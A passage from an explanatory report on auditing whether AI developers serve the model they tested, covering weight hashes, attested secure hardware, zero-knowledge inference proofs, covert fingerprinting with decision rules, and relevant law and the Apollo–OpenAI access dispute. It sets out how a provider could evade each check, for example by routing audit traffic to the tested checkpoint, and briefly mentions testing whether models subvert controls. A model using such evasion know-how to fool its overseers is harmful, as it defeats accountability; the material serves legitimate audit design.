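*TOPLOC* (2025) describes an earlier scheme of the same kind. The provider finds the largest activations in the model's last hidden layer, typically 128, and encodes their positions and values as a polynomial to save space. The verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the record, allowing for small differences in the final digits. To detect 8-bit attention data on mismatched GPUs with the same high accuracy, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token, while Activation-DiFR needed about 7.

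Both schemes show that the claimed model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with a substitute, run that answer through the real model once and send the resulting activations. Karvonen and colleagues note that the provider still has to run the real model. That deters a host that wants to save money, but not a developer that released a different checkpoint because users find it more pleasant. Token-DiFR doesn't have this gap, since the text itself has to follow from the seed.

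### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that the computer's operator can neither read nor alter what runs there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that links such hardware to a model's weights and answers. The chain runs as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. Nobody can extract the key, and the manufacturer provides a way to check its signatures.
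2. When the protected environment starts, the chip hashes the firmware and the software that it loads.
3. The software creates an encryption key of its own. The chip signs this key together with the hashes. The signed statement is the attestation.
4. The developer checks the attestation and sends the weights, encrypted so that only this environment can read them. The software hashes the weights and stops if the value is not the expected one.
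5. A customer checks the attestation too, and sends an encrypted prompt. The environment returns the answer with a fresh attestation that covers the hash of the weights, the prompt and the answer.

This chain ties the customer's own answer to particular weights, which a hash alone can't do. But it is only as trustworthy as the software in the second step, because a dishonest program could load the committed weights, forward every prompt to another machine and have the chip sign whatever came back. Schnabl and colleagues therefore want the software to be public and only the weights to be secret, so that anyone can rebuild the program and compare its hash. They liken this to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices.

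Customers also have to trust the manufacturer and the chip. Researchers have broken several secure environments by observing side effects such as timing, or by tampering with memory. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon both makes the secure hardware and runs the data center. They suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that people can choose which to trust. However, a flaw in any one of those systems could then leak the weights.

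The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits, on four processor cores. These are its costs and speeds compared with the alternatives:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environment, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of cores, no protection | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no protection, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 |

The protection slowed the model by only about 10%, but the cost more than doubled because the secure environment needed a larger rented machine. Most of the gap between $5.80 and $0.12 comes from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues did not measure a GPU in secure mode, but estimated an overhead of perhaps five times.

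Model size was another obstacle. They noted in 2025 that the largest models require several GPUs, but secure mode on GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 did not extend across more than one. Song adds that the approach depends on particular GPUs and doesn't work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a developer that serves its models on those chips would need another method.

### Tying a benchmark score to a weight hash

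The same hardware can link a test result to the weights that produced it. In an attestable audit, the developer loads its encrypted weights into the secure environment, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and scoring code. Neither side sees the other's material. The environment runs the test and releases a single score, with an attestation that covers the hashes of the weights, questions and code. It publishes the attestation in a public log.

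When a customer later uses the model, the environment looks up the audit in the log and runs the weights only if their hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with evidence of the audited score, so the customer can check both the published benchmark result and that the same model is answering. The benchmark questions stay private, so a developer can't train on them beforehand.

Because secure environments had little memory, Schnabl and colleagues allow a developer to audit a quantized copy and serve the full model. A further attestation proves that the copy was made from the full model, and they treat the copy's score as a valid approximation. This option weakens the link, because the attestation doesn't show that the two models behave alike. In their own tests, the quantized model scored 51.4% on MMLU inside the secure environment, while the 16-bit model scored 58.9% on a GPU. They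 attribute the gap to precision and to a shorter maximum text length. An audit of the quantized copy would therefore have understated the score of the model in use.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip or an inspector. The developer commits to its weights *W* and then proves, for a prompt *x* and a seed *r*, that the answer is

*y* = F(*W*, *x*, *r*),

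where F is the model's computation. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, adds the condition that the server must not choose the seed. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights, which a developer with secret weights would insist on.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation at random points takes much less work than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that

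[1 2; 3 4] × [2 0; 1 1] = [4 2; 10 5],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The checker picks a random pair of numbers, say (3, 5), and multiplies it by the second matrix to get (6, 8), then by the first to get (22, 50). Multiplying the claimed product by (3, 5) gives (22, 55). The results differ, so the claim is false, and indeed the last entry should be 4. With large matrices this check is far cheaper than the full multiplication. If the random numbers come from a range of about two billion and all arithmetic is modulo a prime of that size, a false claim passes at most about once in two billion tries.

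In a real proof, the checker doesn't have the matrices. The developer commits to the weights and intermediate results, then proves that these hidden values are consistent at random points it could not predict when it made the commitment. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) does this one layer at a time. Each layer's proof checks that layer's weights against the public Merkle root, and the layer's output must match the next layer's input. Wang measured complete layers only at sizes well below those of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and projects that proving all 12 layers of GPT-2's smallest version would take about 14 minutes.

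The computation also has to be exact. Ordinary serving isn't, so most proof systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, whose outputs can differ from the original's. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Solberg's versions of two newer Qwen models score within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU. If a developer proves the whole-number version but serves the ordinary one, the proof covers a model that customers don't use.

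### How large a model can be proved

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a proof system it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a way to detect a routing service that swaps models or an attacker who tampers with the answers.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested FlashProve on the public weights of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token. One H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second, so a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds when the system handles many requests together. The proof is 18.8 MB, and checking it takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done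 once for roughly 16 million requests. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

The table compares several systems, each running on one GPU. FlashProve's time is calculated from its speed and covers a batch of 24 requests.

| System | Model | Amount proved | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
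| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One pass through the model | 803 s | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | About 220 s | Yes |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares the times per token that published systems report, which range from about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds. Sable is at the low end, and FlashProve is below the range.

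The speeds aren't directly comparable because the systems prove different things. According to Solberg, whose system is a rival, FlashProve by default checks only the most likely next token after the 1,024-token text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as a valid shorter reply. Sable proves the whole reply, including the sampling and the decision to stop.

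Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a developer's secret weights, and recommends the current version for open models. The proofs are also large, at 135 MiB for a reply of 4,096 tokens. FlashProve is therefore more practical for secret weights, even though it proves less.

The software could also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers used Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol and one slow version of the checking program, but they do not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code agree in every detail.

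### Proofs that check only part of the work

A developer can do less work by proving only a random sample of the computation. Song's FlashProve-Next records the intermediate results of the ordinary service, commits to them after each answer and then proves a few hundred randomly chosen blocks. It allows each block a small rounding error, so the developer doesn't have to serve a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. The commitment covers the hidden system prompt and sampling rule as well as the weights.

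If a fraction *σ* of the work is wrong and the proof samples *k* blocks, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − *σ*)^*k*.

A provider can try again in private until the random choice misses the bad blocks, so *k* has to be large. With the default *σ* of one half, the system takes 105 samples from each of three groups. A provider that got half of one group wrong would pass with a probability of 2^−105 per attempt. Even with 2^64 attempts, its chance of passing at least once would be only about 2^−41.

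Song acknowledges that under the default thresholds, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. That is tolerable if the concern is a host saving money, but replacing half the tokens in a safety-critical answer could change its meaning completely. Lowering the threshold to one tenth would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the proving work. The system is also at an early stage. Its main result is a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights, which took 450 seconds. Part of the argument that this faster version hides the weights is unfinished.

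*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking much less of the computation. The provider commits to every activation. The verifier picks one number in the output and checks that it follows from the previous layer's activations and the committed weights, then picks one of those activations at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. Isolated checks had worked badly because a substitute's computation often looks consistent until the late layers. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. But the guarantee covers only models whose behavior differs substantially from the committed model's, so it offers little protection against a neighboring checkpoint, and the revealed activations leak information about the weights.

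*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs of randomly sampled layers for models from GPT-2 up to Llama 2 70B, although the result for the largest model comes from a single run. Song notes that the prototype still uses a whole-number model and is not zero-knowledge.

### Proved benchmark scores

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed publishing test scores with zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without further contact with the prover. The developer proves the model's output on every question in a public test and publishes the proofs with the score. Anyone can confirm that the score came from a model with one fixed set of weights, which stay secret. If later answers come with proofs against the same commitment, customers can check that they are using the model that was tested.

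FlashProve is fast enough to make this practical for a simple test. The 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond would take about half an hour on one GPU if each fitted into 1,024 tokens and the model replied with a single letter. Leading models now often reason for thousands of tokens before they answer, so a realistic run of the test would exceed FlashProve's limit. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens, but it doesn't hide the weights.

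### The methods compared

| Method | What it establishes | Who must cooperate | What to trust | Cost | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | The inspected file is the committed one | Developer, and an inspector with access to the servers | The inspector's access and tools | One reading of the file | Show an honest hash of an unused file |
| Replay with a shared seed | Sampled answers are what the committed weights would write, within a tolerance | Developer, who supplies weights, seeds and hidden text | The inspector, and the way answers were selected | One fast pass of the model per answer | Supply only answers from the tested checkpoint |
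| Secure hardware | A signed answer came from known software and weights | Developer and chip manufacturer | The manufacturer, the chip and the software | About 2.2 times on ordinary processors; perhaps 5 times on GPUs | Send traffic around the secure machine to customers who don't check signatures |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An answer, or part of it, follows from the committed weights | Developer | The cryptography and the checking program | About 72 to 94 times normal serving for FlashProve | Prove some answers and serve the rest from another model |

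Replay looks like the best compromise for a developer that keeps its weights secret but will let an inspector hold a copy. It takes little computation, checks the text itself and needs no hardware changes. Its main drawback is the security risk of the extra copy, which the inspector could reduce by working in the developer's data center on an inspector-controlled machine. Secure hardware is better if the two sides can't agree on an inspector. Proofs take too much computation to attach to every answer for now.

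### Choosing answers to check after delivery

A developer doesn't have to prove every answer if it can't predict which ones an auditor will pick. It could sign each answer when sending it, along with the hash of the weights it claims to have used. Later, an auditor would choose a random sample of these signed answers from customers who agreed to share them. For each sampled answer, the developer would have to prove that the claimed weights produced it or let an inspector replay it. Any answer the developer could not support would count as a failure.

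As with donated conversations, selective routing doesn't help the developer. Mixing becomes much easier to detect too. Suppose the developer substitutes a share *s* of the answers and every substituted answer fails the check. The chance that at least one of *k* checks fails is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. To reach 80%, the auditor needs these numbers of checks:

| Share of requests replaced | Checks of signed answers | Requests in the coin-flip test |
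|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 4,900 |
| 1% | 161 | 490,000 |

These figures assume that the check is exact and that honest answers never fail. If a slightly retrained checkpoint changed only one token in 20, a proof of one random token would miss the substitution 95% of the time. Proofs that use a whole-number version of the model can also fail honest developers. FlashProve's whole-number version of Maverick disagreed with the 16-bit model about the most likely token at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another, so a developer that honestly served the 16-bit model would often fail. Replaying whole answers avoids both problems, but the check has to tolerate numerical noise, so one short answer provides little evidence.

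The developer would also have to keep the seed and the hidden text of every request for as long as an auditor might ask for them. This raises privacy concerns for a service with many millions of users, and a developer that promises to delete conversations quickly could be checked only in the short time before it deletes them.

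## Putting an automated audit together

No single method covers every way a developer could cheat, but an auditor can combine several. It makes sense to start with covert checks that require few resources and demand an inspection only if they reveal something suspicious.

Larkspur, a fictional developer, keeps the weights of its model Heron secret. It claims to serve the public with the same weights that produced its published test results.

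### Before the release

Two weeks before launch, Larkspur publishes one hash of Heron's weights and another of its system prompt and settings. An independent evaluator hashes the files on the machine that runs the final safety tests and gets the same values. Larkspur can't later claim that it tested a different checkpoint, but it can still serve users a different model, system prompt or settings.

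The evaluator then records a fingerprint on a machine that Larkspur can't observe, using 4,200 obscure factual questions, like those in KBF, that Heron answers consistently. Finding them would take some work, since that is about six times as many as KBF kept for any one model in its main experiment. When the evaluator asks them all again, Heron departs from its recorded answers 84 times, or 2%. This puts its true mismatch rate below 2.6% with 99% confidence, and the evaluator assumes 3% to allow for small numerical differences on the public servers. The evaluator also repeats some of the published benchmarks on the same machine, to check that the fingerprinted model matches the published scores.

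Since Larkspur has never seen the questions, it can't store Heron's answers to them. But a late change to the weights at this stage would leave the fingerprint describing the wrong checkpoint. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another two days later, according to a list miclchen compiled with AI help in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An evaluator who had enrolled the first checkpoint would have had to start again with the second.

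### Covert sampling and the decision rule

After launch, the evaluator sends 300 unused questions through 20 ordinary accounts over three weeks, mixed in with other requests. This defeats a router that relies on recognizing known accounts or questions. A router that detects obscure factual questions as a type could still send them to the tested checkpoint.

The evaluator fixed the decision rule in advance. If at least 15 of the 300 answers differ from the record, the evaluator runs a second round with 300 new questions. The evaluator confirms the alarm if at least 16 of the new answers also differ.

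| What the public gets | Mismatch rate | Chance of failing round 1 | Chance of failing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, at the assumed upper limit | 3% | 3.9% | 0.08% |
| Heron after a little more training | 5% | 54% | 23% |
| Heron, with a tenth of requests going to a cheaper model | 6.8% | 92% | 80% |
| The cheaper model only | 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A single round with the alarm set at 20 mismatches would have about the same false alarm rate but would detect the 10% mix only 57% of the time. The second round adds little work because an honest service seldom reaches it.

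Using new questions in the second round stops Larkspur from passing by correcting its answers to the first. But Larkspur would probably fail again if something innocent and lasting, such as a new system prompt, had raised the mismatch rate.

### From an alarm to an inspection

Suppose the two rounds produce 21 and 23 mismatches. The evaluator asks Larkspur which weights, precision, system prompt and routing rules it used on those dates, and keeps sampling while it waits. If the mismatches disappear the day after Larkspur receives the request, it has probably changed something.

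An explanation is useful if the evaluator can test it. If Larkspur says that it now serves 8-bit weights, the evaluator can quantize the committed file in the same way and ask the copy the same questions. If the copy's answers differ from the record about 7% of the time, the explanation fits. Larkspur must still show that its published results hold for the 8-bit copy. This step resolves most discrepancies caused by faults or honest changes, but a dishonest developer could offer an explanation that happens to fit.

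In the last step, the evaluator inspects answers that Larkspur has been signing. The evaluator picks 161 of these answers at random from customers who agreed to share theirs. Larkspur supplies the random seeds and any hidden text, and the evaluator replays the requests on the committed weights. With 161 exact checks, there is an 80% chance of exposing a developer that substitutes 1% of its answers. Replays should also be better than the fingerprint at catching a slightly retrained Heron, though this is untested.

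Larkspur could still evade the inspection by deleting logs early, or by giving different treatment to customers who share their conversations. If Larkspur had kept no seeds, the evaluator could instead use a declared audit with canaries collected from the public endpoint. That audit would provide weaker evidence, since Larkspur could search its logs for the canaries.

### False alarms across many audits

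An auditor who monitors a whole market needs a lower false alarm rate than one who checks a single model. Testing 100 endpoints weekly means 5,200 tests a year. If every endpoint served the correct model, a 5% false alarm rate would still produce about 260 false accusations a year, while a 0.1% rate would produce about five.

The false alarm rate also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose one of the 100 endpoints serves a substitute and the test has 80% power. In an average week, a 5% false alarm rate gives 0.8 true alarms and about five false ones, so only 14% of alarms are correct. With the two-round rule, which has a false alarm rate of 0.08%, about 91% are correct.

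The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for running many tests, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in 5,200 tests at or below 5%, an auditor should count a result as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.00001. This reliably limits false alarms but greatly reduces the power to detect real differences.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee with somewhat more power. The auditor sorts the *n* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/*n*, the second with 0.05/(*n* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Every endpoint before that point is flagged. Suppose five endpoints have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.6. Bonferroni's limit is 0.01 for all five, so it flags only the first endpoint. Holm's procedure also flags the second, because 0.011 is below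 0.05/4 (0.0125). It stops at the third, because 0.02 is above 0.05/3 (about 0.0167).

Wu and colleagues used Holm's procedure to correct the p-values for the seven endpoints in Ventor-QTest. They calculated each p-value from 20,000 simulated audits, so the smallest possible value was about 0.00005. All six outside hosts had a corrected p-value of 0.00035, which is seven times that minimum, and their true p-values may be much smaller. An auditor applying Bonferroni's limit to 5,200 tests would need over 100,000 simulations for each test.

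A looser method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It would flag four of the five endpoints in the example. It suits an auditor deciding where to send a second round of questions, but Holm's method or a stricter one is more appropriate for deciding whether to name a company in public.

### Testing while the answers arrive

An auditor may want to stop early when the evidence is already overwhelming, but repeatedly checking the results with an ordinary test raises the false alarm rate. If the auditor runs a 5% test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate is about 19%, not 5%.

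A sequential test lets the auditor check the results continually as they come in. The auditor keeps a running likelihood ratio that compares two hypotheses, for example a mismatch rate of 10% and the permitted 3%. The ratio starts at 1. Each mismatch multiplies it by 0.10/0.03, or about 3.33, and each match by 0.90/0.97, or about 0.93. The auditor raises an alarm if the ratio ever reaches 1,000.

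If the true rate is 3%, the average multiplier is 0.03 × (0.10/0.03) + 0.97 × (0.90/0.97) = 1, so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 0.1%, no matter how often the auditor checks the ratio.

If Larkspur replaced Heron completely with the cheaper model, this test would raise an alarm after about 13 questions on average instead of 300. It would need about 570 questions to catch the 10% mix. It would probably never catch the retrained Heron, because a 5% mismatch rate makes the ratio shrink over time. A second test comparing 5% with 3% would catch the retrained model after about 1,200 questions, or four monthly audits.

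A switch is also slow to detect after a long honest period, because the first ratio would be close to zero after one ordinary month and would take a long time to rise again. The auditor can start a new fast test every month and run the slow one all year, as long as they divide the permitted error among all the tests.

### What a larger budget buys

The methods in earlier sections need between 8 and 4,000 requests per check.

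| Method | Requests per check | What a failed check suggests |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 8 | A different model, out of a list of known ones |
| Border inputs (B3IT) | 15 | Some change since the baseline, even a tiny one |
| *Forty Questions* | 40 | A different model, out of a list of known ones |
| IRIS | 80 | A clearly different model answering a large share of requests |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | A different model, a 4-bit copy or changed sampling |
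| Model Equality Testing | 250 | A change to the weights or the settings |
| KBF | About 300 | A model that remembers different facts |
| Ventor-QTest, one-token part | 600 | A shift in answer probabilities, often from settings |
| *AgentProv* | 1,000 | Different weights, usually despite a new system prompt |
| GPQA-Diamond, 16 runs | 3,168 | A published score that the public model doesn't reach |
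| Moonshot's first verifier | 4,000 | Faulty tool calls |

A method that uses fewer requests can be more sensitive. Fifteen requests with border inputs can reveal a single step of training, which 16 runs of a benchmark would almost certainly miss. Extra requests mainly help the auditor identify what has changed or directly check something customers care about. Collecting reference answers from the trusted copy can also take more requests than the audit itself. The rank-based test needs 10,000 of these answers, whereas Wu and colleagues' method needs only 12 requests to the trusted copy, however many endpoints it tests.

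Most of these checks cost between a few cents and a few dollars, so money is rarely the limit. The bigger problem is that a developer can easily notice a burst of 4,000 similar requests. The cheapest change detectors are therefore best for weekly checks, and the evaluator can run the 300-question audit only once a month or after a detected change.

### What the law says about versions

The example assumes that Larkspur cooperates. A real auditor would need access to the final checkpoint, notice of later changes, and some penalty for a developer that lies. Current law provides parts of this.

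The most detailed text is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission (2025). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary and meant to help companies comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign it commit to fully assessing a model's most serious risks before putting it on the market, and again if later changes undermine the result. But they need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", which could allow them to rely on tests of an earlier checkpoint. The Code also requires a safety margin for improvements in capability after the assessment, so developers have to plan for the released model differing a little from the tested one.

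After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models similar to ones already judged safe are exempt. Two other provisions would help an identity audit. Developers may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce risk, so they would break the commitment if they searched the results for questions to recognize later. They also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

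However, the developer sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators and may give them access through its own interface. The developer would then know whose requests to route to the tested checkpoint. The Code does not clearly protect an auditor who buys anonymous accounts outside this arrangement. The European Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

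According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to a California Legislature analysis. Large developers decide what counts as substantial and must describe how they decide. An update like the August one to GPT-5.6 Sol might or might not qualify.

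SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own safety framework, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). This could cover a false claim that the released model passed the tests for biological weapons, but probably not an inflated mathematics score. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. A developer that repeated a false claim after receiving an auditor's evidence of a mismatch would find it harder to rely on that exemption. Lawmakers reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the companies' revenue.

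New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, also allows the state's attorney general to sue large developers over false statements. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Consumer protection law also applies to benchmark scores. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. Under the same policy, fine print might not correct a misleading headline, so Meta's small print about the experimental Maverick would not automatically have excused the advertised score. A first violation usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company disobeys it.

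None of these texts requires a developer to publish a hash or to prove which checkpoint it serves. A published commitment would make them easier to enforce, because the claim "the weights with this hash passed our tests and answer your requests" is either true or false, while people can easily disagree about what counts as "nearly identical".

Notice of changes matters to the auditor because, without it, every honest update looks like a substitution. When Larkspur updates Heron, it should publish the new hash and the date, and let the evaluator enrol the new checkpoint. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna twice in October 2026, so an evaluator of such a model might need to enrol new fingerprints every few weeks.

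### Auditors' own standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, publishes AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions. In a passage quoted by miclchen, AEF-1 says that evaluating a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days. The EU's Code gives the same figure for most risks. Recent tests have been shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had about three weeks with GPT-5.

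The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, proposes four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to withstand a developer that tries to deceive the auditor. Repeating a benchmark through a known account belongs near the bottom of this scale, while Larkspur's audit, which uses covert sampling and replays, is designed to be closer to the top.

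Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows what an evaluator can currently negotiate. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, planned to place staff inside OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026 to review the company's internal tests of model behavior. OpenAI must approve the staff. It covers the computing costs, but Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, and will publish which requests for further access OpenAI granted or refused.

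Two of the terms would hamper an identity audit. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a developer tested one checkpoint and released another, the tested one might well count as an internal model. The evaluator could then be unable to publish the comparison that revealed the switch. It could still report the comparison to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings.

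### The dispute between Apollo Research and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors.

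For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data, records of changes made during training and researchers who could explain them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms at length. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the program but wrote that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

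NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She objected that only two of the four groups seemed allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to employees not already approved.

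In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was limiting the assessment to "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, calling Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also objected that Apollo was trying to sway OpenAI's decisions before the two sides had finished talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, saying that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the claims in question.

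The published terms favor Apollo's reading, since they refer to models and checkpoints in the plural and cover evaluations and internal use as well as training. But the word "selected" left the choice to OpenAI, and Chen's reply concerns only the initial access. Talks were continuing as of December 5, so the final scope may be wider. Nightingale is not a party to the agreement. Transluce has its own agreement, and said before the dispute that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

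The dispute matters for checking whether a developer released the model it tested, although Apollo wasn't checking that at OpenAI. An evaluator confined to one part of one model's training can't follow a checkpoint from the safety tests to the public service. Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentioned that a late checkpoint had replaced the tested one, a fingerprint could provide that independent evidence.

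Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects more broadly to relying on tests of the final checkpoint. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before its release, and the risk depends heavily on the company's monitoring and procedures. An identity audit of the public model would reveal nothing about internal harm or these safeguards.

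### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Security is the developer's best reason for refusing outside evaluators access to the weights. Every extra copy of the weights could be stolen, and every outsider with access to internal systems adds risk. The EU's Code already allows evaluators to work on the developer's premises or hardware, which avoids sending the weights elsewhere. For an identity audit, though, the developer must not see the questions. The two sides could use a machine inside the developer's data center that has no network connection and runs software both have inspected. The evaluator would leave with an encrypted list of questions and answers, and the weights would stay in the data center.

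Developers also worry about trade secrets. This concern is reasonable when assessors read source code or training data, but an identity audit reveals much less. A hash discloses nothing useful about the weights, and a report that 44 of 600 answers differed from the record does not help competitors. Any right to redact non-public information should therefore not cover the comparison result or the version numbers.

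OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but if the developer has substituted another model, it would give the developer time to load the tested checkpoint before anyone else could look. The evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing a hash of the dated answers on the day it notifies the developer and revealing the answers later.

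The remaining objection is that a developer in a close race won't want to hold a launch for 20 business days. Dangerous-capability tests may need that long, but the identity audit doesn't. Once an evaluator has confirmed the hash of the tested weights, the developer can release the model immediately, and the evaluator can enrol the fingerprint from the committed file afterward.
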